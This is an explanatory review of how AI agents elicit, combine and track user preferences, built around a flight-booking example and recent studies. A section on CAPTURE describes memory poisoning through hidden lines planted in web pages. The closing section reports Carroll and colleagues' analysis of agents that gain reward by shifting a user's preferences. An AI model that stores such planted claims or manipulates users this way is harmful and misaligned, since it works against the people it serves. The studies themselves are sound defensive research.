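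It can help to point the agent towards differences that will matter in its later choices. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system in which a language model first looks at examples of the requests it will have to handle. It lists the ways the available options differ and asks the user about any they haven't already commented on. It then writes the answers up as a short list of rules, such as that drinks should always be cold.

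On three sets of ambiguous requests, CLIPR's choices matched the user's preferences in 83, 48 and 67 per cent of cases. Models without any information about the user did so in 50, 28 and 31 per cent. The rules also work with other language models, and a user can read and correct them, which is hardly possible with a Gaussian process. But a rule such as "always cold" doesn't specify how much more the user would pay for a cold drink. For flights, the agent would need a rule that states how much the user would pay to save time.

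### Confident mistakes

All of these methods can go wrong when the agent makes a false assumption about the form of the user's preferences, an error statisticians call misspecification. For example, the user who must arrive within 14 hours and otherwise wants the cheapest ticket picks D when the agent asks "B or D?", because B takes 15 hours. The agent concludes that an hour is worth more than 58 dollars to the user, calculates a regret of zero and books D. C would have met the deadline for 200 dollars less, but the agent never mentioned C, which a weighted sum can't select.

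The usual ways of choosing questions make this mistake hard to discover. Asking "C or D?" would reveal it at once, because the user would pick C, which implies that an hour is worth less than 50 dollars and contradicts the first answer. But the agent is already certain that the user would say D, so it calculates that the question has an expected information gain of zero. A sensible precaution is for the agent to occasionally ask a question whose answer it thinks it knows. It may need to ask more than one, because an agent using the noisy-choice model can treat a single surprising answer as a slip.

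Yang and colleagues avoided a version of this problem by using a Chebyshev utility function. Their Pareto fronts are S-shaped, so a weighted sum would place nearly every user at one end of the curve. A program that used a weighted sum would infer the wrong preferences for anyone who wanted a balance of privacy and accuracy.

A rough assumption can still help at the beginning. Zintgraf and colleagues tried starting the Gaussian process with the estimate that utility is an equally weighted sum of the objectives. This helped when there were few answers, but keeping the estimate throughout eventually gave worse results than starting without it, so they dropped it after five questions. With enough answers, a Gaussian process without such an estimate can learn something close to a 14-hour deadline. But it can only learn about the objectives it is given, so if those are just price and hours, it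 cannot learn that the user wants to arrive before dark.

The noisy-choice model also assumes that people can always choose. A user who is torn between flights B and D may pick each about half the time, and so may a user who doesn't care. The model treats both users as having equal utility for the two flights. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) says that developers often discard answers from people who can't decide. It proposes a model that lets people say that two options are equally good or that they can't be compared. This makes the preferences harder to learn, because the paper proves that, with two or more objectives, no model that handles these answers properly can keep convexity, the mathematical property that makes the usual models easy to fit.

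Training can make an agent less confident when it is wrong. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping task, rewarding it for ranking the right product highly and for using fewer turns. They counted a choice as confident if the model's uncertainty was below the median across conversations.

| Outcome in the shopping test | Before training | After training |
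|---|---|---|
| Right product | 15.2% | 23.6% |
| Wrong and confident | 53.0% | 18.8% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 32.0% | 57.5% |

The trained model still picked the wrong product more than three-quarters of the time, but in most of those cases it was now uncertain. In the flight example, an agent that is unsure about D can also show the user C before it pays.

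## Do people convey preferences better in words or in choices?

A traveller can tell an agent that an hour of their time is worth about 40 dollars, or let the agent infer the figure from the flights they pick. Stating the figure takes only a sentence, which can also include things that past flights wouldn't show. But many people struggle to describe what they want, and an agent that learns from their choices doesn't need a description.

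### An experiment with lotteries

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches directly. They recruited American adults online and had each choose between lotteries in 13 pairs. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Finally, they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs. Their bonus could depend on the agent's choices as well as their own, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Ellis and Huang excluded six people whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted in text, which left 267 participants.

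For each participant, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the 13 earlier choices and another received the written instructions. Both then predicted the participant's choices in the new pairs.

| Information used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
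| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model of risk | 75% |

The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and GPT-5.4 gave similar results. Two choices were as useful as the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose inconsistent preferences. Easy choices were less useful, probably because most people make them the same way.

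A three-point gap is less than half a question out of 13. But an agent with no information about the person got 65 per cent right, so the choices added nine points and the instructions only six. The later choices are also noisy. Ellis and Huang took several of the hard pairs from research on why people answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose people make occasional mistakes, as in the noisy-choice model, and pick the lottery they really prefer 85 per cent of the time. Even an agent that always identified the preferred lottery would then score only 85 per cent, and a three-point gap in scores would mean a gap of more than four points in how often the agents identified it.

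Other features of the test favour choices. Some of the new pairs were earlier ones with prizes ten times as large or with slightly different values, so an agent could do well by repeating the person's earlier answers. The test also treats people's later choices as correct. If someone wrote "take the higher average payment" and then followed a hunch, an agent that followed the instruction would lose a point, even if the person would have been happier with its choice.

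The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to decisions with several objectives. Lotteries differ only in their prizes and probabilities, so people have little else to mention in their instructions. Someone delegating a flight booking has more to mention, such as a deadline or relatives in another city, and may leave more out by mistake. Ellis and Huang suggest future research on choices with more dimensions.

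### Why the instructions did worse

Ellis and Huang think the main problem was that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. Their best evidence is that Claude, working only from each person's 13 choices, wrote better instructions than the participants did. An agent using Claude's instructions did about as well as one using the choices themselves, which shows that words can convey what the choices revealed. But Claude's instructions were more than six times as long, averaging 1,546 characters against 239, so the participants may have lacked patience as well as insight. It also mattered which model wrote the instructions, since those written by GPT-5.4 scored only 71 per cent when GPT-5.4 used them, no better than the participants' own.

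The advantage of choices was larger for people whose preferences were less consistent. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, the preference shouldn't change. Participants could show up to four such reversals. Each reversal lowered the score by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. Among people who showed none, the scores for instructions and choices did not differ significantly.

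Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Another explanation is that some of them were less careful, which would make their choices less consistent and their instructions less useful.

Choices predicted better than instructions for 46 per cent of participants, instructions predicted better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. A single question changes a person's score by almost eight points, so some of these differences must be due to luck. Still, if people do differ in this way, an obvious solution is to let each user pick the approach that suits them.

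Participants weren't good at choosing which agent should act for them. Among those whose two agents differed in accuracy, only 56 per cent chose the more accurate one, which is not significantly above chance (p = 0.133). Most chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Those who chose the agent with their instructions believed it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate. The test is harsh, because a single question could decide which agent counted as better. Even so, the result gives little reason to let users choose an agent by preference alone.

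### Skill at giving instructions

People who know what they want may still differ in how well they can instruct an agent. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested this by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for one agent that would buy a used Toyota and another that would sell it. The buyer could get the car from a dealer for $22,000 and the seller could trade it in for $18,000, so a deal between them would divide $4,000. Participants earned a larger bonus the more their agents won, and they could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting their instructions.

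Differences between the people who wrote the instructions accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in results, according to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on Imas's talk *Agentic Interactions*. The traits the researchers measured, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained only about 17 per cent. A numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63 per cent. *Agentic Interactions* uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goal.

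The study also compared these results with negotiations between people. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers, gives sample sizes of 299 for the agents and 304 for the people. It reports that results varied 16.5 per cent more when agents negotiated, and that about 14 per cent of the agents' deals split the money evenly, compared with 35 per cent of deals between people. eLLMo has a commercial interest in the idea that instructions matter, but the study's abstract also reports at least as much variation among agents as among people.

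These findings probably exaggerate the problem for someone booking a flight. Participants had to explain how to bargain, and a person can be bad at bargaining but still able to say that they hate long layovers. However, everyone had the same goal and the same information about the car, so uncertainty about what they wanted can't explain why some did so much better. An agent that depends on written instructions will serve some users worse than others, and the measured traits would barely help it identify those users.

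Other evidence suggests that people can describe their preferences well if the question is easier to answer. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. The participants then rated how much weight they had put on each attribute. The average correlation between these ratings and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

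About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report. Excluding these participants, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices did, so they were probably drawing on some knowledge of their own thinking.

Unlike Ellis and Huang's participants, who had no list to work from, these people were given a list of attributes to rate. They had also just made 100 choices, which avoids much of the trouble people have in judging importance without a definite range in mind. But even accurate ratings can lead to the wrong flight. In the first home study, the average error was 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a traveller's true weights are 1 for time and 0.85 for price, with both objectives scaled from 0 to 1 among flights A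 to D. B is then the best flight. If the traveller makes an error of that size and rates price at 0.72, the agent books D, which costs 350 dollars more.

### Letting a model ask the questions

An agent can also help by interviewing users, so that they don't have to think of everything. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their judgements in three areas: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some groups open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave others made-up examples to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences without help. In the article task, further groups said which of a series of real articles they would read.

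The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three areas, though the difference for moral judgements wasn't statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. The 388 participants were split across many conditions, with only 20 to 30 people in each group, so the study provides little evidence about which kind of question is best. GPT-4 is also an old model now, although Dai and colleagues found that much newer ones are still poor at drawing out what a shopper wants.

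People who write without help may also state a rule they don't hold. One participant in that group wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer could have caught the mistake by asking about a university address. In the email task, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person, though this may have been noise.

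Unlike in the lottery experiment, words did better than choices in the article task. Open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions than having people judge real articles. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) found something similar when 37 people without programming experience made filters for social media. Written prompts performed better than labelled examples, although people had trouble refining both.

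The likely reason is that articles and posts differ in far more ways than lotteries do. A user may judge articles for five minutes without seeing one about tennis, but can tell the agent in one sentence that they follow professional tennis and don't want tips on their serve. Choices are more useful when options differ in a few measurable ways. Flights are somewhere in between, because price and hours are easy to compare, but the choice can also depend on a meeting, a nervous child or a dislike of one airport.

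In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then traded real goods for them without consulting them again. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and participants were broadly satisfied. However, one agent correctly identified its user's taste but missed that he needed only one snowboard, and bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

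Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about six dollars more per item, almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for those prices, the instruction to bargain hard made no significant difference. An agent can act directly on a price, but it has to decide what "negotiate hard" means. The experiment had no group whose agents learned from past purchases, so it can't show whether interviews convey preferences better than choices do. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, who may be unusually good at talking to Claude.

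### What each leaves out

People can state a limit better in words than through choices. A traveller who must arrive within 14 hours can say so in one sentence, whereas an agent that asks only "B or D?" may wrongly conclude that they value every hour highly. Users can also explain their reasons in words. If a user says they are speaking at a conference that evening, the agent can infer that a tight connection is risky, even if the user never mentioned connections. Words are also useful in situations the user has never faced, such as a first flight with a baby, where no past bookings show what they will want.

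Choices are better than words at revealing an exchange rate the user can't state. A person who doesn't know what an hour is worth to them may still find it easy to choose B over both A and D, and those two choices narrow the range of possible values.

But a choice doesn't show why someone made it. The user may have picked B over A because A left at five in the morning. Past bookings are harder to interpret than answers to an agent's questions, because the agent doesn't know which other flights the user saw. Some bookings reflect habit, such as always using the same airline, and others are mistakes. An employee who picks D on business trips may be spending the company's money. If the agent infers from those trips that the employee values an hour at more than 58 dollars, it may book D for the employee's holiday too, at 350 dollars more than B.

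*Alignment Revisited* (2025), a study of whether language models act on the preferences they state, draws on the economic literature to explain why people's words can mislead. Stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and what is socially acceptable, while actual choices also depend on context and trade-offs. For instance, a traveller may say they avoid short flights for the sake of the climate and then book one whenever the train takes longer. An agent that copied these bookings would predict the traveller's choices well, but it would keep them from acting on an intention they may sincerely hold.

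### When words and choices conflict

Using both sources seems natural, and the lottery experiment suggests how much it might help. The agent with the instructions and the agent with the choices disagreed on 25 per cent of the new pairs. Each pair had only two options, so exactly one agent was right each time they disagreed. Given their overall scores, the agent with the choices must have been right in about 56 per cent of the disagreements and the agent with the instructions in about 44 per cent. An agent that always knew which to trust would have predicted about 85 per cent of choices correctly. No real agent could do that, because people made some of the disputed choices more or less at random, but there is clearly useful information in both sources.

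When Ellis and Huang gave agents both instructions and choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Claude therefore leaned towards the instructions, which were right slightly less often than the choices, though it may have followed them mostly when they were right. Ellis and Huang link the difference between the models to how Anthropic and OpenAI train them, but the models differ in many other ways. If users switch to another model, their instructions could count for more or less than before, without anyone telling them.

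A fixed rule, such as "always follow the instructions", would at least be predictable. This rule makes sense when the instructions state a limit or a new circumstance, since a message about today's meeting should override last year's bookings. It makes less sense when they are vague. A user who asks for something "cheap" but has regularly paid 40 dollars to save an hour would probably be annoyed to get flight A.

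Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, tested agents on conflicts that the available information can't settle. Their benchmark, TANGLE, has 541 invented cases, each with a set of memories about the user and an ordinary request that leaves out the detail needed to resolve the conflict. In 227 of them, the conflict is between different sources, such as what a user has said about themselves and what their behaviour suggests. The five models they tested were better at noticing the conflict than at adjusting their confidence or asking a helpful question.

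Agents did worse when they had to rely on memories that software had extracted from past conversations. The software often kept a fact but lost the context, date or source needed to interpret it. In the flight example, it might store "prefers short flights" and drop "when the company is paying". An agent reading that note wouldn't notice any conflict with a request for a cheap holiday.

Yang and colleagues recommend that the agent choose its response according to the conflict. It can commit to one answer, give an answer for each possible situation, ask the user, wait, or try something reversible. A traveller's agent might hold a refundable seat on B while it asks whether the company is paying. Asking takes some of the user's attention, so it is easier to justify for a 900-dollar ticket than for a sandwich. TANGLE's scoring gives agents credit for expressing doubt and asking questions, but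 it doesn't show whether real users would welcome them.

Users can also help combine their words and choices before the two conflict. In the experiment described in *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two options, and a model then states in words what the choice seems to imply about their preferences. They can confirm, adjust or remove the statement. For flights, the agent could infer from a few choices that an hour is worth about 45 dollars to the user, who could reply that this holds only for business trips. Ellis and Huang's result for AI-written instructions suggests that turning choices into words need not lose much information. However, people may accept whatever the model proposes. A user who has just picked B may confirm the 45-dollar figure because it is already on the screen, and the agent would then have a stated preference that matches the choices only because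 it was copied from them.

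## Do preferences stay fixed, and can agents track change?

A user who confirms in January that an hour is worth 45 dollars may want something different by June. If they book option B every month for most of a year and then pick option D three times in a row, at least four explanations fit the agent's record equally well, and they call for different responses.

| What happened | Example | What the agent should do |
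|---|---|---|
| The user discovered a preference | B sold out once, and they found that they arrive far less tired on D | Replace the old estimate and mention other details the user may not know about |
| Circumstances changed | An employer is paying for flights during a three-month project | Keep the old estimate for other trips and return to it when the project ends |
| The preference itself changed | They have come to dislike long journeys | Give recent choices more weight than old ones |
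| The agent changed the preference | For months it has listed D first and called B "the slow option" | Stop treating the new choices as ordinary evidence, present the flights neutrally and ask |

The boundaries between a change of circumstances, a change of preference and a discovery aren't sharp. A new baby is a change of circumstances, but it will last for years, so the agent may as well treat it as a change of preference. Discovery and change are also hard to tell apart, though the difference affects what the agent can infer from old bookings. B was the user's best flight last year if their preference has changed since, but it may never have been if they have only now discovered what they prefer. In that case, their other habits may rest on missing information too.

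### How often preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences change over periods ranging from hours to decades. Hunger makes people more impatient, and older people put more weight on close relationships. Someone who plans to wait for a larger reward often takes a smaller one once it is available immediately. Choosing can also change a preference, because people tend to like an option more after picking it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A traveller who was torn between B and D and picked D may therefore like D better next month.

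How quickly an agent should abandon an old estimate depends on how often such changes happen. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks or so, they described a new experience they had planned and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again. For 17.5 per cent of the 470 experiences that took place or were under way, two to five of the six ratings changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

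So most events left people's preferences roughly unchanged, but large changes were common enough that an agent handling a year of bookings should expect some. The figure is probably too high for preferences in general, since participants listed the ones they thought might change. It also includes changes in ratings that would have happened without the event. Two weeks is too short to show whether a change lasted.

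### Tracking a preference that can change

An agent can allow for change by assuming that the user's preference has a small chance of switching before each trip. Suppose an hour is worth either 40 or 70 dollars to the user, and write s for the chance of a switch. Before each trip, the agent adjusts its belief:

P(40 now) = (1 − s) × P(40 after the last trip) + s × P(70 after the last trip).

The agent then uses Bayes' rule and the noisy-choice model to update this belief after the user chooses. With the temperature at 100 dollars, a user who values an hour at 40 dollars picks D over B 25 per cent of the time, and one who values it at 70 dollars does so 67 per cent of the time. The agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that the user values an hour at 40 dollars, and the user then picks D twice.

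| Probability that an hour is worth 40 dollars | No switching (s = 0) | Tracking (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After the first D | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| After the second D | 0.56 | 0.36 |

Without tracking, the average value of an hour is now about 53 dollars, so the agent would book B on the next trip. With tracking, the agent first allows for another switch, which raises the probability it assigns to 40 dollars back up to 0.39. The average is then about 58 dollars, and B and D are almost tied.

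The difference is much larger after a long history. If the user had first picked B over D ten times, the agent without tracking would put the odds in favour of 40 dollars at more than 30,000 to one. The user would then have to pick D 11 times before that agent booked D for them. The tracking agent's belief in 40 dollars never rises much above 0.92, because the user could have switched recently. It would book D after the user picked it three times.

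An agent that adapts quickly also reacts to noise. If it set the chance of a switch at 0.2, two choices of D after the long run of B would be enough for it to infer a change. A user who still values an hour at 40 dollars picks D on both of any given pair of consecutive trips about 6 per cent of the time, and on all of any given three less than 2 per cent of the time. Someone who books every month would therefore set off the faster tracker by accident fairly often.

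The tracker also can't determine why the user picked D. After three or more employer-paid trips, it will book D for the next holiday too, and return to B only after the user has picked B once or twice. A better model would keep separate estimates for business and holiday trips, so that one doesn't overwrite the other, but each estimate would then be based on less data.

An agent can also repeat the elicitation from time to time. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, studied displays that show passengers what a self-driving car is doing. Over three days, some of the 74 participants kept rating new designs as an optimiser adjusted the display, while others kept their design from the first day. Continued optimisation improved ratings of trust, safety, mental effort and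 appearance. Colley and colleagues conclude that a system should personalise itself at the start and then re-optimise periodically. However, the first day's search may have been unfinished, so more rounds could have helped even if nobody's preferences had changed.

### Changes mentioned in conversation

Users also talk to their agents, and may mention a new job without saying how it affects the way they want to travel. Li and colleagues built a benchmark for this situation, with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but doesn't say so when she mentions the job. The agent must choose which of five replies suits her. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

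The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent correctly, and ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. All of them chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history.

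Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. But it isn't clear that a good assistant should have known the answer. Many new chief executives still enjoy Socratic discussion, and a language model invented both the event and the new preference. In some of these cases the best response would be to ask the user, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

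*AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, also reports that models have difficulty with changing preferences. How the agent stores its memories matters as well. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one simulated user whose tastes in food change over 20 tasks. One memory system kept an up-to-date summary and crossed out old preferences, such as a liking for pork. The other searched past records for relevant entries. The summary led to better results, mainly because the search often failed to find records it had. This is a single case, but retrieving an old booking without its later correction could clearly mislead an agent.

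#### Genuine changes, jokes and planted claims

An agent that reads web pages and documents has another problem, because someone else may have written the statement it is about to store. A hotel's page could contain a hidden line saying that the traveller now prefers luxury rooms. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on any rule that looks only at where a statement came from and how long ago something last confirmed the old belief:

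share of false claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ measures how different false claims look from genuine changes when an attacker imitates them as well as possible. If δ is 0.2, a rule that accepts only 10 per cent of false claims must reject at least 70 per cent of genuine changes. The agent can do better by using the whole history of the conversation or by asking the user.

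The CAPTURE system can respond to a new statement in six ways: keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, hold the statement back until something confirms it, or ask the user. It asks when it is very uncertain which response is right. It stores lasting values, situational preferences and short-term goals separately, and each type fades at a different rate. Before any learned adjustment, a lasting value keeps 74 per cent of its strength after 30 days without confirmation, while a situational preference keeps 5 per cent.

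Hossain and colleagues tested it on 480 generated conversations. The table shows how often each method followed a genuine change, how often it wrongly stored a joke, typo or weak hint, and how often planted claims affected its responses.

| Method | Genuine changes followed | Wrongly stored | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the full history | 73.4% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| Favour recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
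| Filter by source | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

The method that favoured recent statements caught the largest number of genuine changes in preference but also stored the most noise. CAPTURE caught nearly as many with far fewer mistakes. Part of its advantage comes from training on conversations made by the same generator that produced the test conversations, and another system with the same training data closed most of the gap. An attacker who knew how CAPTURE worked succeeded 24.7 per cent of the time, and filtering by source was slightly safer against such an attacker.

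### Preferences that appear during the task

*ACCORD* (2026) tests whether agents can handle preferences that users leave out, relax or form during a single task. It has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios, with a language model playing the user, and four kinds of preference:

- A firm preference that the user has but mentions only when asked, such as a shoe size.
- A flexible preference that the user would give up at some cost.
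- An unachievable preference, such as an upgrade for under 150 dollars when the cheapest costs more. The user names an acceptable alternative only after the agent reports the problem.
- A triggered preference, which the user expresses only after the agent mentions something relevant. A runner might not want carbon-fibre plates until they hear that a shoe has them.

Triggered preferences are meant to represent discovery, and the agent can't find them by asking general questions. The table gives the average score for each kind of preference in the travel scenarios, where 1 means fully satisfied. It also gives the share of scenarios in which the agent satisfied every preference.

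| Model | Firm | Flexible | Unachievable | Triggered | Everything satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 4% |

In shopping, the same models satisfied everything in 16 to 26 per cent of scenarios but scored only 0.09 to 0.23 on triggered preferences. These were the hardest kind for every model in shopping, but in travel the two best models did worse on unachievable preferences, contrary to the paper's claim that triggered preferences were hardest for every model on both tests. Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent that misses one still gets some credit.

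The agents failed largely because they didn't talk to the user enough. In at least half of its completed shopping tasks, DeepSeek bought something without messaging the user. Telling the models to decide before every step whether to raise an uncertainty didn't solve the problem. GPT and Claude models behaved much as before, while Llama asked so many questions in the travel scenarios that it completed only 22.5 per cent of them, down from 95.7 per cent.

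All five models are now old, so current agents may do better. The test also simplifies preference discovery, because the simulated user's script contains the triggered preference from the start. In one example, the user wants to avoid three airlines but says so only once the subject comes up. A real traveller would already know this and could mention it on seeing the airline's name on the ticket. Still, the result supports having an agent that books flights mention the distinctive features of its choice, such as a missing baggage allowance, before it pays.

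### Acting on new preferences without retraining

Once the agent learns that an hour is worth 70 dollars instead of 40, it can easily choose again from a list of flights. This is harder if it has spent a long time learning a policy, such as a way of booking flights throughout the year, for one particular trade-off. A weight-conditioned policy avoids the need to train again by taking the weights as an input:

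π(a | s, w),

which is the probability of action a in situation s when the user's weights are w. During training, the program typically draws new weights for each practice run, gives them to the network and scores the result with the same weights. The network learns how behaviour should vary with the weights, so the user can change them later without retraining it.

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) instead uses the desired outcome as the network's input. The program records its actions and its total on each objective in every practice run. It trains the network to predict which action led to given totals, then sets gradually better totals as targets. A user could request 9,000 dollars and 120 hours of travel for the year, then switch to 6,600 dollars and 180 hours after losing a job. This method can also learn policies that no weighted sum would select, like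 flight C.

But a network that accepts new weights doesn't necessarily respond to them properly. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained weight-conditioned agents to play three games and ran each with 30 different sets of weights. For each objective, they measured Spearman's rank correlation between its weight and how well the agent did on it. A value of 1 means a higher weight always came with a better result, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a higher weight always came with a worse one.

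| Game | Objective and correlation | Objective and correlation | Objective and correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos: 0.87 | Dropping pieces: 0.73 | Rotating pieces: 0.70 |
| Team battle game | Experience: 0.74 | Deaths: 0.52 | Towers: 0.06 |
| Snake | Deaths: 0.96 | Food: −0.16 | Corpses: −0.66 |

When de las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the Tetris agent's weights halfway through a game, from dropping pieces and making combos to rotation alone, it soon began rotating pieces much more often. In the battle game, however, the weight on towers had almost no effect. In Snake, a higher weight on the corpse objective lowered the score on that objective instead of raising it. The researchers suggest that the design of the rewards, the training or the game itself could be responsible.

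An agent can choose correctly and still show a weak correlation. Flight B is the best choice whenever an hour is worth between 30 and 58 dollars, so an agent should book B throughout that range. But if an agent maximised the weighted sum, raising one objective's weight while keeping the others in proportion would never make it do worse on that objective, so the result for corpses is hard to excuse.

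Standard measures did not reveal these failures. Hypervolume, for example, measures how much of the space of possible outcomes an agent's results dominate. An agent that ignored the weights had a higher hypervolume than the weight-conditioned agent in both Snake and the battle game. A developer who checked only that score could release an agent that plays well but ignores changes in the user's preferences.

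### When the agent changes the preference

So far the agent has only tracked preference changes that it did not cause. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the case where the agent's own actions can change what the user wants. An ordinary Markov decision process scores every action with one fixed reward function. In their version, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the reward function R_θ depends on θ, the user's current state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the situation and θ.

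An obvious goal for the agent is to satisfy the user at every moment, by their preferences at that moment. It would then maximise

R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …,

where each term scores one step by the user's state of mind at that step. This goal can reward the agent for changing the user. Suppose a traveller values an hour at 40 dollars and books B every month. Counting time at that rate, each trip costs them 1,150 dollars. If the agent persuades them that an hour is worth only 20 dollars, they will prefer A, which costs 800 dollars at the new rate. The agent's score improves by 350 dollars a trip, although no flight has got better. By the traveller's original preferences, each trip is now 50 dollars worse.

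The persuasion might annoy the traveller at first. If this lowered the agent's score once by 600 dollars, the agent would make up the loss after two trips. Planning further ahead can therefore give the agent more reason to influence the user. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the user has two possible states of mind and can't change back after switching. If the agent can earn a higher average score after the switch than before it, influence becomes the best strategy once the agent plans far enough ahead.

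Planning only one step ahead can also fail. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes people trust a site less, and a program that ignores the future doesn't account for that lost trust. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight goals that differ mainly in which of the user's preferences count.

| Goal | Preferences that count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has at each moment | It can pay to make the user easier to satisfy |
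| Final reward | Those the user has at the end | The original preferences don't count at all, so influence is even more attractive |
| Initial reward | Those the user had at the start | The agent may hold the user to preferences they have outgrown |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the agent | The agent can't help the user improve on them, and influence may still pay |
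| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the agent must leave their development unchanged | Often the agent can do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the agent plans poorly |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and influence may still pay |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to have | Often the agent can do nothing |

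An agent judged by the user's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that serves his initial ambition would encourage him to write, and so change his preferences in a way he would later think was for the worse. It would then keep encouraging him however unhappy he was.

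Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which applies dominance to one person's possible preferences. The agent may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user could come to have. Among the permitted policies, it picks a Pareto-optimal one, treating each set of preferences as an objective. Suppose a traveller might value an hour at 40 or 70 dollars and, without the agent, would keep buying B out of habit. The agent could book the same flight for 20 dollars less. But it could never book D, which is 110 dollars worse than B when an hour is worth 40 dollars, even after a promotion had raised the traveller's value to 70.

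The agent therefore has to risk unwanted influence, forgo some ways of helping, or rely on someone's judgement about which influence is acceptable. The analysis uses small invented examples and assumes that the agent knows every preference the user might develop. It also depends on how the user would have changed without the agent, which nobody can observe directly. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because choosing the agent's goal is difficult even then. They are cautiously optimistic, because people who haven't solved this problem still often help friends whose preferences are changing.

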